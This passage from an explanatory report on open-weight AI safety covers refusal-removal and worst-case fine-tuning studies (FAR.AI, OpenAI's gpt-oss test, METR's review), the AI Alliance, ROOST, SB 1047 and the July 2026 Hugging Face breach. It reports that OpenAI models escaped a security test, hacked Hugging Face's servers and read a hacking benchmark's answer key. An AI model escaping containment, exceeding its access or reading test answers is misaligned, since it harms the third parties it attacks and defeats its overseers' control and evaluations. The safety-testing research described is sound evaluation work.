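If a model complies with almost nothing before modification and almost everything afterwards, the gap is roughly its knowledge score, so it should be wider for larger models, which know more. The study adds evidence that size didn't protect the refusals. If larger models had kept refusing after modification, the gap could have stayed the same or narrowed.

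The method has weaknesses. A model that never refused could score 0.25 by guessing at random, because it would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. Multiplying the two measures also assumes that a model is as reliable on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist modification. Some of the modified models also gave worse answers to harmless trivia questions. Their ratings fell by 10 to 30 points, although the larger models lost less and one type of modification did almost no damage.

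The FAR.AI team also looked at what developers had published about their own tests. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba had published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek reported none for its R1 model. As far as the team knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

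### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The following month, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI published a test of this kind. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe deliberately making a more dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss open-weight models. They point out that other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight models by measuring how often the models refused unsafe prompts. A determined attacker would remove those refusals, so OpenAI wanted to know the most harm such a person could do with the model.

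The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods, and made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused. They also gave it extra training to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and kept the altered models private. They didn't test self-improvement, the other severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

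The researchers wanted to know whether the modified gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms and whether it was more dangerous than models people could already download. To judge absolute danger, they used OpenAI's "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that threshold. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. To judge whether gpt-oss added to the existing danger, they compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

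One biology test, made up of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why testing only the released model was not enough. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified version beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

The results as a whole were less alarming:

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against unmodified open models |
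|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form threat questions | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting real laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

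SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the modified gpt-oss performed as well as o3, a result less favourable to OpenAI's case than the company's own tests. But the modified model was still worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, but the improvement was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. On simulated company networks, none of the models completed a single attack without hints. The researchers blame general failings such as poor time management and giving up on promising ideas too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. A well-funded attacker working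 in private might manage that many, but the number would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

OpenAI states in the gpt-oss model card that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss. In the invented example's terms, gpt-oss had a large safety gap on the questions it refused but a small margin over its rivals. Wallace and colleagues say that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

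### How strong the case for release was

OpenAI modified gpt-oss but not the rival open models. The rivals would probably have done better after the same treatment, so gpt-oss's real lead was probably smaller than the researchers measured, which counts in favour of OpenAI's conclusion.

Other limitations could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the researchers gave the model only basic tools, and they did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, the researchers infer from another result that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting that material back. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This result also means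 that cutting the data did little to make the model safer.

Most of the tests measured intermediate steps in making a weapon, such as spotting a mistake in a protocol, and none measured whether a novice could make a weapon.

The reassurance about absolute risk depends on o3 being below the High threshold, a judgment OpenAI made alone. o3 was not far below it, and by July 2025 OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The researchers warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. They also advised developers to watch the absolute risk because small increases add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

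The 2025 finding that modified gpt-oss could not break into a simulated network is no guide to what the open-weight models available now can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed in July 2026 that open-weight models closely trailed the closed frontier.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. One reviewer was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2025) saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training material, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

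METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full capability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counts nine. Neither count is a good guide to how important the changes were. METR had marked six of its recommendations as urgent, and it thinks OpenAI implemented five of these and partly addressed the sixth.

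Several of the urgent items concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. The o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so a modified gpt-oss that passed it might have been the first model to beat experts on all four. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran every model. It also added training on flawed protocols, so that a poor result would be less likely to reflect inadequate training. At METR's urging, it stated its assumptions about the attacker and published results that helped readers distinguish refusal from inability.

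OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as High. It first replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had arrived at them. This is the weakest part of the case for release, because the study was meant to help establish whether a modified model reaches the High threshold, and nobody outside the company can check what that threshold is.

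METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR also points out that the study didn't cover the case of a biology start-up, with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker, that might retrain the model for legitimate work and then publish the result, which other people could develop further.

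Despite these limits, the review improved the study. It also produced a public record of what OpenAI did and did not change, which is more than outsiders had for Llama or DeepSeek R1.

### Tests suited to open releases

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed models, which miss the risks of publishing weights. They propose a set of approaches, called proportional evaluation, that takes account of those risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the standards numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

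A wider group of researchers takes a similar view in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, and that developers rarely do this. It adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Testers can show that a model can be made dangerous by doing it themselves, but if they fail, a more skilled or better-funded attacker might still succeed.

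Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and its ordinary evaluation of the model was far from a worst-case test. Meta inferred the model's cyber risk from Muse Spark's, which is reasonable up to a point because Muse Glimmer is weaker and so unlikely to be better at hacking. But Meta's tests with added filters overstate the protection in the downloaded model, and a hostile user will run it with even less protection than the download has.

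*Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) describes a better approach. Apertus is a Swiss family of fully open models, meaning that the developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The team reports that it made a version of each release candidate with the refusals removed, tested it and gave outside evaluators access to it. The team also carried out a manual review that could block the release, but the full report of that review is available only on request. Removing refusals is a less demanding test than OpenAI's, which also trained the model in dangerous fields, but it shows what a model can already answer but would normally refuse to.

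Developers have reasons to hesitate before running a worst-case test. It produces the kind of model people worry about, which the developer then has to keep secure. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their work because a detailed account could help attackers. A test on OpenAI's scale also needs specialist staff and expensive computing that a university group may not have.

These arguments count more against the full version of the test than the simple one. Dombrowski and colleagues did most of their work on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which any company that can train a leading model can easily afford. Such a company can measure its model's safety gap even if it can't afford to imitate a well-funded attacker.

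*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends that developers estimate the safety gap before they start training, based on the finding that the gap widens with scale. An early estimate is more useful because a developer that waits until the model is finished has already chosen the model's size and training data, and after release it can't change those choices in copies that other people hold.

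## The AI Alliance, ROOST and pooled safety work

Safety tools cost money to build, and a test means more when several companies accept it than when each designs its own. Two coalitions have tried to pool this work. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, two days before Meta announced Purple Llama. ROOST, a non-profit that gives online platforms free safety software, launched in February 2025. The Alliance also lobbies against laws that it thinks would make open models impossible to publish, which makes its safety work harder to judge.

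### The Alliance's launch

The Alliance began with about 50 members, including AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Hugging Face, Stability AI, NASA, the Linux Foundation, CERN and more than a dozen universities. According to CIO Dive, IBM and Meta wanted to speed up AI innovation "while ensuring scientific rigor, trust, safety, security, diversity and economic competitiveness". They planned a governing board and a technical committee to set standards for the Alliance's projects.

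OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's AWS stayed out, so the Alliance started without the companies behind the leading closed models.

The AI Alliance also started without a definition of "open". Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, asked IBM's Sriram Raghavan for one, and he said the Alliance didn't have a view yet. He wanted a working group to develop a framework with several levels of openness and to decide what developers should always make open. Researchers had recently called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and Lazzaro thought Meta might be trying to change the ideal instead of meeting it. She also wondered whether the project would mainly help large incumbents, although she saw some balance in members such as CERN.

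Leaving "open" undefined made it easier to recruit both the Linux Foundation and a company that published only its weights. But members who haven't agreed on what counts as an open release will struggle to agree on what a developer should do before making one.

### How the working group operates

Members of the Alliance start and manage their own projects, which others can join. A Trust and Safety working group handles the Alliance's safety work. The AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* page lists two co-leads, Dean Wampler of IBM and Joe Spisak, the Meta product director who complained in 2023 that nobody had a "ground truth" for evaluating models. Organisations and individuals can apply to join, and the Alliance reviews each application. The group meets for half an hour every two weeks, or about 13 hours a year.

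By the end of 2024 the group had more than 230 participants from over 40 organisations, according to the AI Alliance's review of its first year. One of its first products was a "living guide", a growing catalogue of safety tools and advice. Members had already made much of what it lists, including Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark.

In December 2024 the Alliance added an evaluation initiative with three parts:

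- A taxonomy, which lists the things a deployer might want to test for, both in general and in fields such as finance and healthcare.
- Safety BAT, a public dashboard that compares safety benchmarks with one another. If two benchmarks rank the same models in nearly the same order, a deployer gains little by running both.
- A "reference stack", a package of existing open-source testing software, which the Alliance released as an early version 0.1.

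A hospital that wants to offer patients a chatbot could use the taxonomy to decide which risks matter, the dashboard to pick tests and the stack to run them. This helps an organization with no safety team, but the hospital would still have to decide what score is good enough.

### The 2024 survey

The working group also surveyed the Alliance's members about their safety practices. Spisak, Greco and colleagues describe it as a survey of 100 members but report 110 responses, so either the 100 is rounded or some organisations answered more than once.

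Respondents rated their concern about safety in their applications at about 8 out of 10. The main reason for this concern was legal worries, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. The EU's AI Act was the law they thought about most, wherever they were based. Their most common applications were chatbots, coding assistants and summarisation, and the most popular models were OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. Two thirds had not come across a use too risky to deploy, a finding described in the write-up as "running counter to many narratives".

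The survey's respondents said better safety evaluations were the main thing missing, ahead of automated red-teaming and better guardrails, and they didn't trust the benchmarks they had.

The survey over-represented large enterprises, which supplied about half of the respondents but made up only 19 per cent of members. Start-ups were 35 per cent of members but a much smaller share of respondents. This imbalance could skew the averages. For example, if enterprises had rated safety at 9 and everyone else at 7, the survey's average would be 8, but an average weighted by membership would be about 7.4.

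Even a perfectly balanced sample would only show the views of organisations that chose to join a pro-openness coalition. These are mostly well-meaning deployers, so the survey is decent evidence that such organisations want better tests, but poor evidence about misuse. A firm that builds a summarisation tool has little reason to know what others are doing with modified copies of the same model, so the two-thirds figure isn't relevant to the critics' main worry.

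Spisak and colleagues concede in the same write-up that safety had been "less of a focus" while companies kept releasing open models. They list ten open-source guardrails, all of which a deployer has to choose to run. Their reading list does include one paper on tamper-resistant safeguards for open weights, which they say shows that such safeguards are possible "in principle".

### Sharing, testing and binding

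A coalition can share tools, set common tests or bind its members to release rules. Each is more demanding for members than the last. A company that has already built a filter can share it with little extra effort. A common test can embarrass a company whose model does badly. A release rule might stop a company from publishing a model, for example by requiring every member to test new models with the refusals removed and to hold back any that exceed an agreed risk limit.

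| What a coalition can do | Whom it mainly restrains | What the AI Alliance did |
|---|---|---|
| Share tools | Careless deployers, and hostile customers of firms that use the tools | Published a catalogue, guides and software |
| Set common tests | Careless deployers, and developers who care about their scores | In part: helped people choose tests, but set no pass mark |
| Bind members to release rules | Developers, before a hostile downloader gets the weights | No sign of any such rule |

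The Alliance comes closest to a common test with AILuminate, but that belongs to MLCommons, which is a member with its own programme.

The Alliance has a code of conduct, but its accounts of its work from 2024 to 2026 never mention a rule governing members' model releases. Its help page says that members of its trade association pay fees and that members of its research body are expected to contribute resources. Meta's behaviour in 2026 is consistent with the absence of a release rule. While a leading member, it kept one leading model closed, published the weights of another and judged the second against Meta's own criteria.

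Binding rules would be valuable because a developer that delays a release for safety testing may lose users to one that doesn't. If all the members made the same promise, none would risk losing users to another member by keeping it. They could still lose users to developers outside the coalition, and rivals who agree to hold back products can run into competition law. These obstacles may explain why the Alliance never tried to set binding rules. But without such rules, its safety work can't do much about people who download a model to do harm, since they don't need its guides.

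### The campaign against SB 1047

The Alliance was more assertive with legislators. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that placed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. The state Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill was meant to avoid the "more catastrophic possibilities" that experts had warned about. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to a safety research organisation, was one of the bill's three co-sponsors.

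The AI Alliance came out against California's SB 1047 in May. The Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* has two main technical objections.

One objection was to the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down a covered model and all its derivatives. The bill covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or models with similar performance. The Alliance pointed out that developers lose control of a model once someone else downloads it, and that the bill didn't explain how a shutdown could then work. No open model was yet that large, but the Alliance thought the requirement would freeze open development at its 2024 level.

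The other concerned an exemption for models without a "hazardous capability". Under the bill, a model had such a capability even if the danger appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The Alliance argued that few models, if any, would qualify for the exemption, because fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything". Developers would also have had to decide, before they had trained a model, whether the exemption applied.

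The Alliance was right to object to the shutdown duty, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Critics see the same fact as a reason to be much more careful before release.

The fine-tuning objection is weaker, because a law can limit how much effort the test assumes an attacker will make. OpenAI set such a limit a year later in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. Without a limit the test would be useless, since someone with an unlimited budget could train almost any model to do almost anything. The test that the Alliance called nearly impossible was close to the one safety researchers now regard as right for an open release.

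The Alliance wanted legislators to regulate risky applications instead of models. It asked that, if they kept the bill's structure, they make the exemption workable, limit other duties to cases where developers have control, and add exceptions for responsible open-source developers who take "adequate mitigations".

Legislators met part of this request by limiting the shutdown duty in the final bill to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. In a second statement, the AI Alliance said that its concerns remained, that the bill placed "undue burdens" on open-source development and that a veto would allow a more balanced approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after lobbying by many other companies and groups as well.

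The bill's supporters answered its opponents without singling out the Alliance. Fortune (2024) reports that opponents feared developers would be liable for what customers did with their models and that the bill would concentrate power in a few rich companies. Wiener and his allies called these fears nonsense, and he described the bill as "a light touch, basic safety bill". Lazzaro's worry about incumbents is closer to a criticism of the Alliance, but she raised it at the launch, before there was any safety work to judge.

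The Alliance argues that its safety work and its advocacy serve the same end. It says open weights let outsiders find flaws, give small companies access to models they couldn't build, and make both open and closed systems safer. Its review of 2024 lists the SB 1047 statement alongside responses to two US agencies that were considering the risks of open weights and the misuse of powerful models. In that review, the Alliance criticizes laws that hold developers responsible for risks that depend on how others deploy a model.

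The Alliance is at least consistent, since its free tools help deployers and it asks lawmakers in its policy statements to concentrate on deployers too. A hospital or a bank can reasonably take on that responsibility, but someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital won't, which leaves the developer as the last party able to prevent the harm. The Alliance's tools don't replace the duties it opposed.

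### The Alliance since 2024

The Alliance later separated its research from its lobbying, at least formally. In June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025), which had more than 180 member organisations, announced that it had set up two non-profits, a research and education body covering open data, evaluation and safety, and a trade association for advocacy, standards and technology. Anthony Annunziata, a director at IBM, and a representative from Meta were to co-chair both boards. The head of MLCommons joined the research board.

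As of mid-2026, the association's page is blunter than the 2024 statements. The AI Alliance warns there that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open-source models. Dues pay for a publicity campaign, policy explainers, education for Congress and federal agencies, and a proposed policy framework. Top-tier members get a seat on the committee that steers policy. The page lists events, publicity and project support for members, but no safety conditions they must meet before releasing a model.

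The Alliance also plans to help build models. In April 2026 it launched Project Tapestry, a platform for training a shared open model across many institutions, with Yann LeCun as chief science adviser (AI Alliance, 2026). Participants would keep their own data and could adapt the shared model to their own laws and values. If Tapestry succeeds, the Alliance will have to decide for the first time when a powerful model is safe to publish. It could then set a release test without persuading each member to accept one.

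The AI Alliance was the only large industry coalition for open models until July 2026, when Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. IBM and Dell, both founding members of the AI Alliance, also joined Nvidia's coalition. Sweezy (2026) notes in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the new coalition too.

### ROOST and the problem of rebuilding the same tools

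ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) grew out of a problem that online platforms had before anyone was using chatbots. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) traces it to 2018, when Twitter bought Smyte, a company that scanned other companies' sites for abuse and spam. Half an hour after announcing the purchase, Twitter cut off Smyte's customers, including the chat platform Discord, which had to build a replacement from scratch. Safety engineers told ROOST's founders that they had repeatedly built the same tools at different companies.

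ROOST began at Columbia University and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. Its founding partners were OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several philanthropies. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among the launch partners. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) puts its funding at more than $27 million for four years. In *Launching ROOST*, the organization's president, François, gives the figure as $28 million and stresses that ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization".

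Platformer points out that ROOST makes tools and leaves the rules to the platforms. Partners agreed to use the software and contribute code. As with the Alliance, they made no promises about how they would release AI models, but ROOST never set out to govern releases. It also didn't campaign against SB 1047, which had already failed when ROOST launched.

### What ROOST has released

ROOST's two main products had reached version 1.0 by October 2026. Osprey is a rules engine that detects and stops abuse as it happens, and Bluesky and Discord use it. Coop is a system for reviewing suspicious content and acting on it. In July 2025 ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from the start-up Cove and spent several months rebuilding it so that platforms could run it on their own servers.

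Coop's most important use is detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material. It compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known material, and can also send them to a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material. A trained reviewer then checks what the system flags, and Coop can send a report to the American clearing house for such cases.

This lets ROOST's tools work in cases where a chatbot's filter can't. Someone who runs an image model at home can switch off every safeguard around it, and the images they make are new, so they match no existing fingerprint. But if they upload an image to a platform with a good classifier, the platform may still catch it. Because the tools restrict only the spread of a model's output, they offer no protection when the harm never passes through a platform, as with most cyberattacks or help with a weapon.

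ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that a small messaging company pays $260 a month to run Coop, 60 per cent less than the alternatives, and that in two weeks the company found 19 threats to children it would otherwise have missed. In November 2026 an international registry of open technology listed Coop as a "digital public good". ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) cites a larger, unnamed platform that cut its safety team's costs by about 95 per cent. These figures come from ROOST and satisfied users, and the number of threats caught doesn't show how many Coop missed.

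### ROOST's part in gpt-oss-safeguard

ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight filter that applies whatever policy a deployer writes. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) describes months of joint technical work before the release on 29 October 2025. Discord and SafetyKit also took part, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

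On the same day, ROOST opened its Model Community, where people who use open safety models compare results, share what works and report failures. The community is useful because OpenAI doesn't help people install or debug the model on their own machines.

Other companies have since added models. In August 2026 Roblox said it would contribute three, including a filter for voice chat in 30 languages. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports that this filter catches 61 per cent of violations when set to flag 1 per cent of harmless speech. In October the safety company Musubi contributed PolicyLM, a much smaller model that scores a message against several parts of a written policy at once and is fast enough for live chat. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) advise on which model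 to use for which decision, starting with how accurate it is on the platform's own policy, which is sensible because the open filters behave so differently on the same material.

### From tools towards tests

Child-safety classifiers had an even worse measurement problem. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that "no one can say how well those algorithms work". They wanted developers to publish model cards, short documents describing a model's purpose, performance and failures. The law restricts who may handle the material needed for testing, and no company wanted to be the first to publish its weaknesses.

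ROOST used Coop's design to put mild pressure on developers to document their classifiers. Coop shows users a model card for every outside classifier connected to it, with empty fields where the developer hasn't supplied information.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for abuse images, free to approved organisations and connected to Coop from the start. Its model card was the first for any such classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). OpenAI helped fund ROOST, so ROOST's praise for the card isn't independent, but the card does disclose that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

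In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests of these systems. ROOST has begun a research project on their accuracy, led by the child-safety researcher Rebecca Portnoff. If the project produces a benchmark that companies accept, platforms can compare classifiers without relying on each developer's own figures.

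## The Open Secure AI Alliance and the July 2026 letter

Supporters of open models had long argued that openness helps defenders, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave them a real example. Nvidia used it to launch a coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

### The breach and the models that refused

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers uploaded a malicious dataset that ran commands on one of the company's servers. They then stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. AI agents carried out the whole campaign in many thousands of actions, but Hugging Face didn't yet know which model the agents used.

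OpenAI published its own account on 21 July. The agents were its models, which had escaped from a security test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the models reached the production database and read the answer key to ExploitGym, a hacking test. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and brought in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

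After Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, its staff had to work out what the agents had touched. They first tried using leading closed models, through commercial services, to read a log of more than 17,000 actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

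The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours, and the credentials in the log never left the company's servers.

Closed providers had good reason to be strict. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Trump administration blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models in June after reports of a gap in Fable's cyber safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model until the company could offer assurances about similar safeguards. A month later David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that guardrails had "impaired defensive security". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him accusing the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

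Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### The letter of 24 July

The letter was a response to both the breach and the release of Kimi K3. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had just released this open-weight model, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes Kimi K3 as the trigger, at a time when the Trump administration was considering action against open models.

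On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports much of the world's open-source software. Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

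They also argue that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Their case has three parts:

- Inspection. Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
- Many defenders. Attackers already use advanced AI, so the people protecting hospitals and banks need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses.
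- No single point of failure. If society relies on a few closed models, one breach or fault can affect everyone who uses them.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that a developer loses control of a model once it is released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. These points make up most of the critics' objection, but the signatories think the right response is to strengthen defenders rather than prohibit open weights.

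The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a test before release can demonstrate a harm, their position is compatible with strict testing. But if the phrase covers only harms that someone has already suffered, the protection will come too late for an open-weight model. They ask the government for computing power and shared research tools, but they don't promise to do anything before publishing their own models.

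### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. Google and OpenAI also stayed out at first but added their names over the weekend, which made Anthropic's absence more noticeable. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply saying that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

The greater of Amodei's two main fears is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. This risk depends little on whether anyone publishes model weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret.

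His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones here, for the same reasons other critics give. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning such attacks.

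He proposes three measures instead. The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another developer's better model. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt under the industry proposals he welcomes.

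Amodei doesn't assume that open models would do badly in these tests. He mentions one promising way to make open weights safer, AE Studio and Anthropic's research on modular training, which builds a model in separable parts. He also admits that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China to take part. He thinks that may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

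He agrees with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but not about safety. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

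Amodei makes the letter sound more certain than it is. The signatories wrote only that openness "may" be an important path to safety. They did state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability, which can be true even if the models help attackers more.

In his own proposal, he also doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails its test. If the developer couldn't publish it, mandatory testing would effectively ban the most dangerous open models, though not open models in general. He also doesn't say whether testers should modify a model before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

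### Who stood to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it loses business when customers switch to free ones. Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its sales. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. The accusation is weaker because he did not ask for a ban. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, although a large company that already tests its models can absorb the cost more easily than a smaller rival.

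The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, and the export controls Amodei supports would keep it from selling its most powerful chips to China. Hugging Face has built its business on open-source AI. Dell sells servers, and software companies such as Replit and Perplexity can build on open models without paying a closed provider for every task. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well because they sell closed models, though both have also released open-weight ones.

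Nearly everyone's position in this dispute suits their business, so motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

### The Alliance's launch and growth

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on the same Monday. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the company argues that the breach showed why defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Converge Digest counted more than 40 organisations at the launch, and eight days later SiliconANGLE reported more than 120 in *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The number of signatories to the letter also grew, to more than 200, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

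| Date in 2026 | Signatories of the letter | Members of the Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Not yet launched |
| 25–26 July | Google and OpenAI join | Not yet launched |
| 27 July | Dozens | More than 40 |
| 4 August | No figure | More than 120 |
| 9 October | More than 200 | More than 100 on its website, with hundreds more applicants |

Nvidia's launch announcement now lists about 120 "inaugural partners", so Nvidia seems to count many later arrivals as founders. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, joined on 19 October. Meta, Google and OpenAI signed the letter but didn't join the Alliance. Anthropic neither signed the letter nor joined. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both founding members of Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to find and fix flaws in important open-source software, and the Alliance says it builds on that project.

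Nvidia controlled the Alliance until 2 September, when it handed the group to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called it "a little troubling" for a single company to direct such a group and asked why Nvidia had not handed it over from the start.

In October, Tech.eu's reporter asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the Alliance was only a symbolic gesture whose members wouldn't really share information with rivals. Weatherford said that its success depended on the members' collaboration and pointed to the number of companies waiting to join. Companies would want to join if membership required little of them and looked good, so their interest doesn't show that members share anything valuable. Weatherford also said that Nvidia was trying to "get ahead of the conversation" about new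 AI laws, so the Alliance has a political purpose as well as a technical one.

### Tools for defenders

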